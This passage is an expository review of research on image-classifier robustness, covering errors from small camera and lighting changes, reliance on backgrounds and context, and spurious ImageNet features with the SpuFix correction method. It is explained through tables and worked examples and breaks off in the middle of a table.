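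The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks protect against shifts of the flat picture. In the first version of the paper, the truly shift-invariant network kept its correct answer under such shifts in 96 percent of cases, but moving the camera still led to errors from 53 percent of its starting pictures. A camera move changes the perspective and which parts of the object are visible, and these designs do not guarantee protection against those changes.

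### How small the changes are

The 1.83 percent is the distance between the old and new camera positions divided by the range of positions. Because that range is wide, a small percentage can be a noticeable move when the camera is close. If the range means the 16 units from one side of the scene to the other, 1.83 percent is about 0.29 units. Moving the camera sideways that far changes the viewing angle by 2 degrees from 8 units away, but by 10 degrees from 1.65 units away.

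The first version of the paper gives coordinates for four examples. In each, the camera was 1.6 to 1.7 units from the middle of the scene. It moved 0.07 to 0.40 units, which changed the viewing angle by about 1, 2, 3.5 and 12 degrees. Some errors therefore occur very close to a correctly recognised view, while others involve a turn that most people would notice.

The search could also adjust camera values other than position. Madan and colleagues report that the point the camera looks at moved by up to 11.6 percent of its range, which shifts the object within the frame. The 6.52 percent for light is the corresponding distance between lamp values. It is harder to picture because a lamp can change in position, aim, size and colour.

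### Average accuracy and the nearest error

The ordinary test measures how often a network is wrong on a random picture, while the search checks whether there is an error within reach of a picture that the network got right. A 71 percent success rate for the search therefore doesn't mean that the network fails on 71 percent of pictures, or that a small random camera movement would cause an error 71 percent of the time.

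ResNet-18 misnames a quarter of random pictures, so a set of ten would contain at least one error 94 percent of the time, and a search through many pictures can be expected to find one. How close the errors are to correctly named pictures is more informative, but it also depends on the error rate. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues from a simple artificial dataset that weakness to small changes follows logically from the amount of ordinary test error. If errors fill a quarter of the range and are scattered all over it, few correctly named pictures can be far from an error.

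The table fits this argument well. The more accurate a network was on random pictures, the fewer errors the camera search found near its correct answers, with only tiny exceptions among the transformers. Much of what the search measures may therefore be the same ordinary inaccuracy that random pictures reveal.

As with rotated pictures, the worst case still matters for a camera that records the same object many times. But if a small change in view or light can cause an error, another small change may correct it, so a robot circling a chair could gain by combining its answers over several frames. To judge the risk, its designers would need to know how often a random change of a given size alters the answer, which a search for the worst change doesn't measure.

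Some of the errors may also be excusable. The published examples include a chair that the network called a table and a table that it called a bed. Without colour or texture, and from half a unit away, some views of these objects could puzzle a person too. The network had to name the starting picture correctly, but it might have done so by a narrow margin or by luck. A fairer test would use only starting pictures that people recognise easily, and check that people still recognise the object after the change.

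### A full range with few pictures in it

A picture can lie inside the training range without resembling any training picture. The ten camera numbers amount to seven independent ones, because some changes, such as lengthening the arrow that marks "up", leave the picture unchanged. Dividing the range of each of the seven into just three parts gives 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations, which is more than twice the number of pictures of each object, even without counting changes to the lamps.

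Pictures of other chairs will help the network with a given chair, so the gaps are narrower than this calculation suggests. An even spread over the range ensures that no region is systematically missing, but some test pictures may still be unlike any the network has seen. The experiment shows that errors can occur without a distribution shift, but not how many of them would disappear with more pictures from the same range.

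### Two explanations for the nearby errors

Madan and colleagues compare two explanations. One is that the network has learned a poorly smoothed decision rule, with narrow spikes of error scattered throughout each class. Regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated rules, should then help. The other is that the rule is smooth but switches between classes in slightly the wrong place, because too few training examples lie near the true boundary to locate it precisely. More smoothing wouldn't correct this error.

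A slightly misplaced boundary may sound harmless, but it can affect most examples when each one consists of many numbers. Suppose that the examples of a class are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. In one dimension, the cube is just a line, and 4 percent of the examples lie within 0.02 of an end. In d dimensions, the share within 0.02 of at least one face is

1 − 0.96^d

This is 34 percent for 10 dimensions and 98 percent for 100. Nearly every example is then close to an edge of its class.

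To test the two explanations, Madan and colleagues used lists of numbers instead of pictures. Every number lies between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other, so any one number is enough to tell the classes apart. Networks trained on such lists classified more than 99 percent of new ones correctly. But unless the training set was extremely large, the search found a misclassified list from the same class near almost every correctly classified one.

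The researchers then plotted the networks' answers around these errors. The errors formed one continuous patch near the edge of the class, with no isolated spikes, as the boundary explanation predicts. Each plot covers only two of the many possible directions, but every plot showed the same pattern.

A simple rule for classifying lists of 100 numbers shows how a network can be almost perfect on random lists and still fail when a list is changed slightly. The rule adds up 60 of the numbers, subtracts the other 40 and chooses the higher class if the result is above 300. Lists from the lower class give results around 0 and those from the higher class around 600, so the rule misclassifies fewer than one random list in ten million. But a typical list from the lower class reaches 300 if each number moves in the direction that raises the result, by 3 on average, which is only 15 percent of each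 number's range. Chance almost never produces so many coordinated changes, but a search can build them up step by step.

### Results that apply only to the lists

Madan and colleagues also used the lists to study the effects of more data, retraining and random starting weights. They did not repeat these tests on the rendered objects.

The search began to fail once there were enough training examples, but the number needed grew quickly with the length of the lists. Lists of 100 numbers needed almost a hundred times as many examples as lists of 20. For lists of 500 numbers, even 10 million examples were not enough.

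Retraining on the errors did not help. The researchers added 20,000 errors to 100,000 ordinary lists of 100 numbers and trained the network again, but the search still found errors every time. They had expected this, because the errors come from within the training range, so adding them only makes the training set slightly larger.

A network's random starting weights strongly affected whether the search succeeded. The researchers took a network that mostly withstood the search and retrained it, changing one source of chance at a time. The search succeeded in 22 percent of cases with different randomness in the training procedure, 8 percent with newly drawn data, and 99 percent with new starting weights. All these networks had trained on 100,000 lists of 20 numbers, so the result may not hold for networks that classify photographs.

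### How far the explanation extends to pictures

The evidence for the boundary explanation is weaker for the rendered objects. Madan and colleagues could not make the same plots for them, because the true boundary between two kinds of object is hard to define. They argue that the rendered errors still support the explanation, since these errors occur without a shift. That counts against any theory that requires a shift, but a badly smoothed rule would also make errors inside the training range. The networks trained on renderings may also not have learned the task well, since they got between 18 and 42 percent wrong, while those trained on lists were nearly perfect on random examples.

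A third possibility is that these errors come from patterns that predict the class well but that small changes easily destroy. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features* that networks rely on patterns like these. Such a pattern could be useful across the whole range of views and still vanish when the camera moves slightly. The rendered results don't rule this out.

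Madan and colleagues also tried the search on ImageNet photographs, using a program that generates a slightly different view from a single picture. They found errors in both ResNet-18 and CLIP, including confusions between a macaque and a baboon and between a rifle and a flute. They excluded views that the program had blurred, but acknowledge that the remaining ones may still fall outside the training distribution. The 2025 version reports similar findings on the CO3D videos of real objects.

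No other group seems to have repeated the rendered experiment. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* is a related study with more than 7 million pictures that vary in pose, position, background, light colour and size, but it doesn't use this search. *Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* (2023) uses a similar search over pose, light and materials, and trains networks on the errors it finds. It reports that this training makes them more robust, so retraining may work for rendered scenes even though retraining on the lists failed.

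## Backgrounds that help and mislead

Unlike Madan and colleagues' renderings, ordinary photographs have backgrounds that a network can use to identify objects. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the errors this can cause with three pictures of cows tagged by Clarifai, a commercial service. Clarifai labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another seaside picture with cows, the closest label was "mammal". Three pictures cannot establish an error rate, and "cow" may have been the sixth label for the seaside ones.

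### Animals at new camera sites

Beery and colleagues measured the problem using camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each site hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the view. The dataset has 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. The researchers trained Inception-v3, the network in Alcorn and colleagues' main experiment, on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten sites. They tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same sites and from nine sites not used in training.

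The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. A sequence is the burst of up to five pictures that a camera takes when something triggers it, and the network's most confident answer is used for the whole burst.

| Input | Known sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Whole pictures, by sequence | 17.7 | 34.5 |
| Cropped animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |
| Cropped animals, by sequence | 7.1 | 15.8 |

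The error rate roughly doubled at new sites in every row. Each site had its own mix of species, so the rocks and bushes at a known site are evidence about which animal is likely to be there. At a new site, that evidence is missing or wrong. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the higher error rate.

Cropping each picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, cut the gap from 22 points to 11. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input, so removing the background may not account for the whole improvement. The remaining gap could come from other differences between sites, such as the type of camera and flash.

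At new sites, finding an animal was easier than naming it. A detector's average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, was about 77 percent on single pictures from familiar sites and 71 percent on those from new ones, and it hardly fell at all on sequences. Training on all the pictures from each site instead of a quarter of them raised naming accuracy at new sites only from 80.6 to 83.4 percent, even with pictures cropped to the animal.

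*The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) made the task harder by moving to a new region with partly different species, and concluded that the methods of the time could not handle it. *WildIng* (2026) tests a new method for this problem on the pictures from the American Southwest and on others from the African savanna. A known site also changes with the seasons, so Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days instead of splitting them at one date. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) studies these changes by dividing each camera's pictures into successive intervals, up to 30 for one camera.

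### Cutting objects out of their backgrounds

Camera sites differ in more than their backgrounds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the background by cutting up and recombining ImageNet pictures. They grouped the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, to form ImageNet-9. A program traced each object's outline so that the researchers could paste the object onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a class chosen at random. To create pictures with no object, they covered the box around the object with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the same picture.

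The table shows the percentage accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks. One learned only the nine broad classes, and the other learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on nine classes | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| Object on a matching background | 89.9 | 82.3 |
| Object on a random background | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| Background only | 43.6 | 17.8 |

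Cutting out an object and pasting it onto a new background leaves rough edges and lowers accuracy even when the new background matches. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured dependence on the background as the difference in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds. This difference was 14.3 points for the first network and 6.0 for the second. Across all the networks they tested, it ranged from 13 to 22 points after training on nine classes and from 6 to 14 after training on ImageNet.

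Xiao and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained networks depend less on backgrounds, though they could not find out why. The smaller gap between accuracy on matching and random backgrounds doesn't make those networks more reliable when the background is wrong. The two ResNet-50s did about equally well on random backgrounds, and the gap was smaller for the ImageNet-trained network because it gained less from matching backgrounds.

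Networks trained only on backgrounds reached 40 to 50 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Part of that accuracy comes from the object's size, which the box covering it still reveals. A network trained only on objects against a black background scored 23 percent on the background-only pictures.

In the paper's tests, 87.5 percent of objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. Like the worst angle in the rotation experiments, this is a worst case, and accuracy on random backgrounds is a better guide to average performance. Some backgrounds were much more misleading than others. The worst one, from an insect picture, made the network answer "insect" for 52 percent of objects from other classes.

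Xiao and colleagues also estimate that the network needed the background to classify about 35 percent of the pictures correctly. They counted pictures that the network classified correctly in their original form but misclassified when the object was pasted onto a random background. That figure is probably too high, since misleading cues in the new background or the pasting itself may have caused some of the errors.

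Training on pictures of objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, where the background would have helped.

### Why even the best predictor errs

Some of these errors would remain even if a network weighed the background exactly as its training pictures justify. Suppose that half of the training pictures show cows and half show other subjects. Grass is behind 95 percent of the cows and 10 percent of the other subjects. The best prediction combines the evidence by multiplying odds:

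odds of a cow = prior odds × evidence from the body × evidence from the background

Cows and other subjects are equally common, so the prior odds of a cow are 1. In one picture, a cow stands on a beach, and its body's appearance is ten times as likely for a cow as for another subject. Only 5 percent of cows have no grass behind them, compared with 90 percent of other subjects, so the background multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.90, or 1/18. The final odds are 10/18, a probability of about 36 percent, so the predictor classifies the picture as something else.

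Suppose a picture shows an empty field, and the evidence from the centre of the picture is five to one against a cow. The evidence from the grass is 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5 to one, in favour. Together they give odds of 9.5 / 5, or 1.9 to one, in favour of a cow. That is a probability of about 66 percent, so the predictor wrongly reports a cow.

The multiplication assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent once we know whether the subject is a cow, which means that cows on beaches must look the same as cows on grass. This is often untrue of real photographs, for example if cows in fields are usually farther from the camera. The arithmetic would then change, but the background could still outweigh the body.

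Both answers are calculated correctly from the training pictures. Only 36 percent of the training pictures with no grass and a body like the first one show cows. The predictor goes wrong on pictures where cows appear against each background at different frequencies than in training. On a seaside farm where cows stand on sand as often as other subjects do, the background doesn't help identify a cow, and the same body should give a probability of 10/11, or 91 percent.

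A clear view of the animal makes the background matter much less. If the evidence from its body favors "cow" by 1,000 to one, the probability that the animal is a cow is 98 percent, even on a beach. Real networks may not weigh the evidence this well, and a network that learns to detect grass more easily than cows could rely on grass even more than the frequency of cows on grass justifies.

### When context helps

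The background carries real information, so a system that ignores it loses accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) cites studies in which context also helped people recognise objects faster in low-resolution pictures. The same should hold when an object is dark, far away or partly hidden.

Kattakinda and Feizi (2022), in *FOCUS*, accept that context can be useful but argue that people use it selectively, since they don't need it when they can recognize the object itself, while networks use it indiscriminately. They collected about 21,000 real photographs of ten kinds of object, including ships on grass and planes on water, and every classifier they tested did worse in the uncommon settings. Some of that loss may be unrelated to context, because the uncommon settings also include night, fog and rain, which make the object itself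 harder to see.

Shetty and colleagues studied one kind of context, the other objects in a picture. They erased one object at a time from COCO photographs and had a program fill the hole. A classifier's score for "keyboard" should be higher when the monitor is erased than when the keyboard is. In 34 percent of cases, this did not hold for at least one of the other objects, and the classifier often missed keyboards that had no monitor nearby.

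They then trained the classifier on edited pictures, with a penalty for breaking the rule. The violations fell to 25 percent, and its average precision on ordinary pictures stayed at 0.60. On a separate set of real photographs with unusual combinations of objects, average precision rose from 0.50 to 0.52. The classifier therefore became less dependent on context without a measurable loss of precision, whereas Xiao and colleagues' training on random backgrounds did reduce performance. One difference is that Shetty and colleagues kept the ordinary pictures in the training set, so the classifier could still learn which objects usually appear together.

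### Small objects and objects in corners

If an object provides weaker evidence as it gets smaller, a misleading background should impair recognition of small objects more. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested this on ImageNet, where the object fills about half of the picture on average. They cut out the rectangle around each object, shrank it and pasted it onto a background from which a program had removed the original object. The background came from either the same picture or a different one. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent. The model scored 80.2% on unaltered pictures.

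| Share of the picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| 9/64 | 62.2 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| 1/16 | 45.8 | 36.7 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

For objects in the centre of the image, changing the background lowered accuracy by 17 points at the largest size and by 34 points, or about three quarters, at the smallest. Size mattered much more than position. Moving the object to a corner made almost no difference at the largest size and lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points at the smallest.

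Part of the drop in accuracy on random backgrounds may be due to labelling, because a random background can contain things larger than the pasted object. A person asked to name one thing in the image might also choose one of those.

Standard ways of varying the training pictures, such as blending two pictures or erasing parts of one, raised accuracy on objects in their own backgrounds but lowered it for objects in the corner of random ones, from 46.6 to 36.4 percent at the largest size. Further training on equal numbers of pictures from all 12 combinations worked much better, raising accuracy on the smallest objects against random backgrounds to about 54 percent in both positions. But the test pictures were made by the same cut-and-paste procedure, so the network may have learned partly to detect a pasted rectangle, which wouldn't help it recognize a small animal in a real landscape.

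### How much CLIP-type models depend on background

CLIP-type models learn from far more varied pictures than ImageNet offers, but they also do worse on unusual backgrounds. A widely used test is CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of animals on common and rare backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found that a CLIP model misnamed 32.1 percent of the animals on common backgrounds and 46.6 percent of those on rare ones. They doubt that the background explains the difference, because the two groups also differ in pose and viewpoint, and CounterAnimal's creators chose the groups based on CLIP's accuracy.

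To find the cause of each error, Agarwal and colleagues grouped similar patches of the picture, blocked one group at a time inside the model, and measured how far the match between the picture and the model's chosen name fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the patches that mattered most lay mainly outside the object. Only 6.2 percent of the errors on common backgrounds and 7.3 percent of those on rare ones were background-driven. By these figures, such errors affected about 2 in 100 pictures with common backgrounds and 3.4 in 100 with rare ones, which accounts for little of the 14.5-point difference between the two groups. Confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, were far more common.

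This method may miss part of the background's influence because it shows which parts of the picture supported the wrong name, but not which parts counted against the right one. In the cow example, the beach contributes to the error by making "cow" a less likely answer, but the support for the wrong name could still come from the animal's body.

Backgrounds caused a larger share of errors, 15.6 percent, in the researchers' own test, COVAR. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, such as a kitchen or a railway track, and then varied size, viewpoint and other properties. The new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 by about 24 percentage points on average, with almost no loss for some classes and a loss of more than 50 points for others. The editing may have altered some of the objects, so the 24-point drop could overstate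 the effect of the background.

Shrinking the objects had the largest effect, as in the ImageNet experiment. Across 18 CLIP-type models, it raised the share of errors caused by the background to between 28 and 51 percent. The most accurate model correctly named 65.2 percent of the pictures with new backgrounds and 39.3 percent after the objects were shrunk. Its background-driven errors rose from about 5.5 to 18.5 per 100 pictures.

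Larger models were generally more accurate, but the share of their errors driven by the background was not clearly smaller. Agarwal and colleagues say that carefully selected training data reduces dependence on the background. Their table supports this only weakly, because the share of background-driven errors for shrunken objects was 30.2, 30.5 and 50.7 percent in three models trained on the same selected data, DataComp-1B. The model with the highest share divides the picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while the other two use patches 14 or 16 pixels wide. Larger patches may combine a small object with its background, which would make the two harder to separate.

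### Recognising the object and the whole picture separately

One remedy is to remove the background before recognition. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) compares this with a method that uses both the object and its background. A detector first draws boxes around possible objects without naming them, and scores each box on how much its contents look like a complete object. A classifier then labels the contents of each box and, separately, the whole picture.

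Let w(k) be the detector's score for box k and p(k) the classifier's confidence in its answer for that box. The program picks the box with the highest product w(k)·p(k) and uses its answer if

w(k)·p(k) > w(1)·p(whole)

The program multiplies a box's detector score by the classifier's confidence in its label for the box. It uses that label if the product is larger than w(1) × p(whole), where w(1) is the highest detector score in the picture and p(whole) is the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole picture. Otherwise, it uses the label for the whole picture. Suppose the highest-scoring box has a score of 0.8. If the classifier labels the box "cow" with confidence 0.7 and the whole picture "seal" with confidence 0.6, the products are 0.56 and 0.48, so the answer is "cow". If the cow is a dim shape that the classifier labels "rock" with confidence 0.3, but it labels the whole picture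 "cow" with confidence 0.9, the products are 0.24 and 0.72, so the program uses the whole picture's label, "cow".

The table gives accuracy in percent for ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP2, a recent CLIP-type model. Hard ImageNet contains classes that are strongly linked to particular backgrounds, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual poses and places.

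| Test | ConvNeXt, whole | ConvNeXt, object only | ConvNeXt, combined | SigLIP2, whole | SigLIP2, object only | SigLIP2, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 74.4 | 57.3 | 73.1 |
| CounterAnimal, common | 87.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| CounterAnimal, rare | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
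| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |

Removing the background helped ConvNeXt most on the unusual pictures and hurt both models on Hard ImageNet. The combined method came close to the better of the two single answers in every row of the results, and often beat it. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of that gain may come from having two attempts at each picture.

Much of the gain on ObjectNet also comes from magnification. Cropping every picture to its middle, without looking for the object, raised ConvNeXt's accuracy from 25.7 percent on whole pictures to 37.5 percent, almost as high as the detector did. Many classifiers routinely crop this way, so the whole-picture accuracy is a low baseline.

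The combined method depends on the classifier's confidence on the whole picture being comparable to its confidence on the object alone, and a misleading background can make a classifier confidently wrong. In Spawrious, a set of artificial dog pictures, each breed appears against one kind of background in training and another in the test. ConvNeXt scored 37.9 percent on whole pictures, 94.3 percent on the dogs alone and 83.0 percent with the combined method, which evidently chose the whole-picture answer many times when that answer was wrong.

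The method's other weak point is finding the object. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) tested an earlier version that gave the detector the correct label to search for in ImageNet pictures. A ConvNeXt trained on cropped objects then scored 85.6 percent. In the 2025 paper, where the detector was not given the label, a similar classifier scored 81.5 percent, slightly below the result for whole pictures.

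Many mushroom species grow only in certain surroundings, so a system that ignores the background loses useful information. On a set of fungus photographs, ConvNeXt's accuracy, averaged across species, was 47.6 percent on whole pictures, 45.0 percent on the fungus alone and 48.2 percent with the combined method. The 2024 paper reports a much larger benefit for BioCLIP, a model specialised in living things, whose accuracy doubled from 18.6 to 37.8 percent. That can't be right as stated, because BioCLIP scored 16.9 percent on the fungus alone, and a rule that picks one of two answers can be right only where at least one of them is. Its accuracy could therefore be at most 35.5 percent, the sum of the two separate scores. The 2025 paper reports only a slight improvement.

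## Classes predicted when only the usual surroundings are present

In the cow example, even the best predictor reported a cow in an empty field. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Yannic Neuhaus and three colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for errors of this kind. Besides the empty bird feeders labelled "hummingbird", they found graffiti labelled "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves labelled "koala".

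### Two kinds of harm

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful only if it is enough on its own to make a classifier name a class that isn't in the picture, so they don't treat every use of context as a fault.

In a spurious class extension, the classifier applies a class label to pictures that show only the usual surroundings of that class. A bird feeder is visible in 15 percent of the hummingbird training pictures, and another 15 percent show part of one. No other class contains these feeders, so using them as evidence for "hummingbird" never causes an error in training. For the same reason, the ordinary test is unlikely to reveal the problem.

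A spurious shared feature appears in two classes but more often in one. For example, jets of water appear in pictures of both fountains and fireboats, which spray water to fight fires. The jets are more common in the fireboat pictures, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". This error does lower the test score, because "fountain" is also one of the classes.

One feature can cause both problems. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear in pictures of bees. Classifiers therefore label some pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

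### Splitting a class score into components

The search for such features starts at the last layer of a ResNet-50. This layer receives 2,048 numbers that describe the picture. To score a class, it multiplies each number by a weight for that class, then adds up the products and a constant. Looking at the 2,048 products one by one would take too long, and a single one may respond to several different things. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds which products rise and fall together across the training pictures of a class. It gives another exact way to write the score s of a class for a picture x:

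s(x) = m + a(1, x) + a(2, x) + … + a(2048, x)

Here m is the average score of the class's own training pictures, and each a is how much one component raises or lowers the score from that average. For example, one hummingbird component is high when a feeder is visible.

To see what a component responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey picture and adjusted its pixels to increase the component's value as much as possible, within a fixed limit on how much the picture could change. For the feeder component, the resulting picture shows a feeder and no bird. Ordinary networks produce meaningless noise in this procedure, so the researchers used a robust ResNet-50, already trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. That training lowers accuracy, and this network correctly names only 57.4 percent of the ImageNet validation pictures.

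For each class, the researchers took the 128 components that varied most and kept the ten whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. One researcher then looked at each generated image, the five training pictures with the highest values of the component, and heat maps of the areas responsible for those values. A component counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five pictures consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps mostly missed the object.

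Each class took about 45 seconds, and all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. The first person marked 337 components. A second person checked them and rejected 15, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

The number of spurious features found depends heavily on the method. An earlier search by Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi found 630 in 357 classes, but it counted harmless ones too and examined single numbers instead of components. Yet it reported none for 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later chose for their test set. Both lists are probably incomplete.

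### Finding real pictures without the object

A generated image of a feeder only suggests that real feeders will cause errors. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by the value of each spurious component and searched the top-ranked ones for pictures without the object. For hummingbirds, they examined 625 photographs that the robust network had labelled "hummingbird". In 77 of these, there was no hummingbird and three ordinary classifiers made the same error. For freight cars, the number was 179.

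The Spurious ImageNet test set covers 100 of the features, with 75 pictures each. A picture was included only if two people agreed that it showed the feature without the object. At least two of four classifiers (the robust ResNet-50 and three ordinary convolutional networks) also had to label it as the missing object.

The last condition means that the four classifiers together get at least half of the pictures wrong by design. The test set can show how strongly a classifier depends on a feature, but not how often it would misclassify ordinary photos of feeders and graffiti.

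In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured how often other classifiers make the same errors. The table gives the percentage of the 75 pictures in each class that received the wrong label. The robust ResNet-50 was the only classifier used in selecting these pictures.

| Classifier | Hummingbird | Freight car | Koala | Fireboat | Gondola | Flagpole |
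|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older version | 60 | 73 | 48 | 67 | 49 | 95 |
| ResNet-50, newer version | 37 | 89 | 51 | 68 | 73 | 97 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 33 | 83 | 39 | 45 | 51 | 97 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 93 | 99 | 48 | 64 | 99 | 100 |

The three outside classifiers averaged 58 to 69 percent across the six classes, compared with 84 percent for the robust network. The errors carry over to networks that were not used to choose the pictures, though not every network makes them on every picture.

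MaungMaung and colleagues also altered a picture of a red flower that a classifier had labelled "hummingbird". Changing the flower's colour changed the label, but the classifier did not label a backpack in the style of the flower "hummingbird". The test was informal and used only a few images, but it suggests that the network uses a combination of colour and shape, and that "bird feeder" is only a convenient name for that combination.

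### Measuring dependence with AUC

Neuhaus and colleagues compared classifiers using the AUC, or area under the curve. For each class, they took the probability a classifier gave that class on ordinary test pictures with the object and on Spurious ImageNet pictures without it. The AUC is the share of all pairs, one picture of each kind, in which the picture with the object gets the higher probability.

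Suppose a model gives three pictures of hummingbirds probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for "hummingbird", and gives three pictures of empty feeders 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Matching each hummingbird picture with each feeder picture makes nine pairs. The hummingbird picture has the higher probability in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random probabilities would give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

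The table shows the mean AUC over the 100 classes for some of the networks in the study.

| Network | Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 57.4 | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 82.8 | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8 | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.1 | 0.850 |
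| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.2 | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 87.1 | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2 billion captioned pictures, then ImageNet | 87.3 | 0.858 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Full ImageNet database, then 1,000 classes | 87.0 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | Full ImageNet database, then 1,000 classes | 86.0 | 0.917 |

More accurate networks tend to have a higher AUC, but there are large exceptions. For example, ResNet-101 is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 but scores 0.10 lower on this test.

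A classifier can have a high AUC and still make many errors, because AUC depends only on which picture of a pair gets the higher probability. If every hummingbird scored 0.9 and every empty feeder 0.6, the AUC would be a perfect 1, yet the classifier would label every feeder "hummingbird". Something similar happens with the class "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting. A ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 on this class but labelled more than 70 percent of the pictures without a quill as "quill".

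The class "puck", with an AUC of 0.69, shows a different failure. The same network gave that label to all 75 hockey pictures that had no puck in them. In the training pictures, the puck is often tiny or out of sight, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to recognise hockey players and the rink rather than the puck.

### Errors that the list of names makes likely

The list of 1,000 classes has no class for flags, bird feeders or eucalyptus. "Flagpole" may be the closest available name for a photograph of a flag, and a person limited to the same list might choose it too. The very high error rates for "flagpole" in MaungMaung and colleagues' table are therefore weak evidence of a fault in the network. The AUC doesn't avoid this problem, because it uses softmax probabilities, which only measure how likely each class is relative to the others on the list.

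Forced choice doesn't explain every error. The bee on the feeder and the fountain with its jet of water both had a correct name on the list, but the classifiers chose a wrong one. Models that can answer "no" have the same tendency. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models whether an absent object was in a picture, and the models wrongly answered "yes" more often when the object's usual surroundings were present.

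### What larger training sets changed

Training first on the full ImageNet database and then on the 1,000 classes raised the mean AUC from 0.803 to 0.910 for ConvNeXt-L and from 0.850 to 0.917 for ViT-B. The full database has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network can learn that a feeder isn't part of a hummingbird.

Part of the gain could come from having more names to choose from, but the results for ViT-B suggest that this part is small. Its mean AUC was 0.931 with the full list of names and 0.917 after further training on the 1,000 classes, which removed the extra names. Neuhaus and colleagues report a similar small loss for most of the other networks. They include the Swin networks in this pattern, but their results show that these improved. Swin-B rose from 0.808 to 0.877 after further training on the 1,000 classes.

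The number of pictures seems to matter less than the labels. ConvNeXt-L did worse after training on 2 billion pictures with captions than after training on the 14 million in the full database, although its ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same. A ResNet-50 trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 0.850, practically the same as one trained on ImageNet alone. The training methods also differed, so these comparisons can't establish the cause, but they fit Neuhaus and colleagues' explanation that a network benefits most when the misleading feature has a name of its own in the training data.

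### Removing a spurious component

Because the class score is a sum, a program can take one component out of it. Neuhaus and colleagues call their method SpuFix. It subtracts each spurious component from the score of its class whenever that component is positive:

s′(x) = s(x) − max(a(i, x), 0) − max(a(j, x), 0) − …

Here i, j and so on are the spurious components of the class. Negative values stay in the score, so a picture without a feeder doesn't score higher.

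Suppose that hummingbird pictures score 10 on average, that only two components matter, and that no other class scores more than 6:

| Picture | Average | Bird component | Feeder component | Score | Score after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 10 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 11 |
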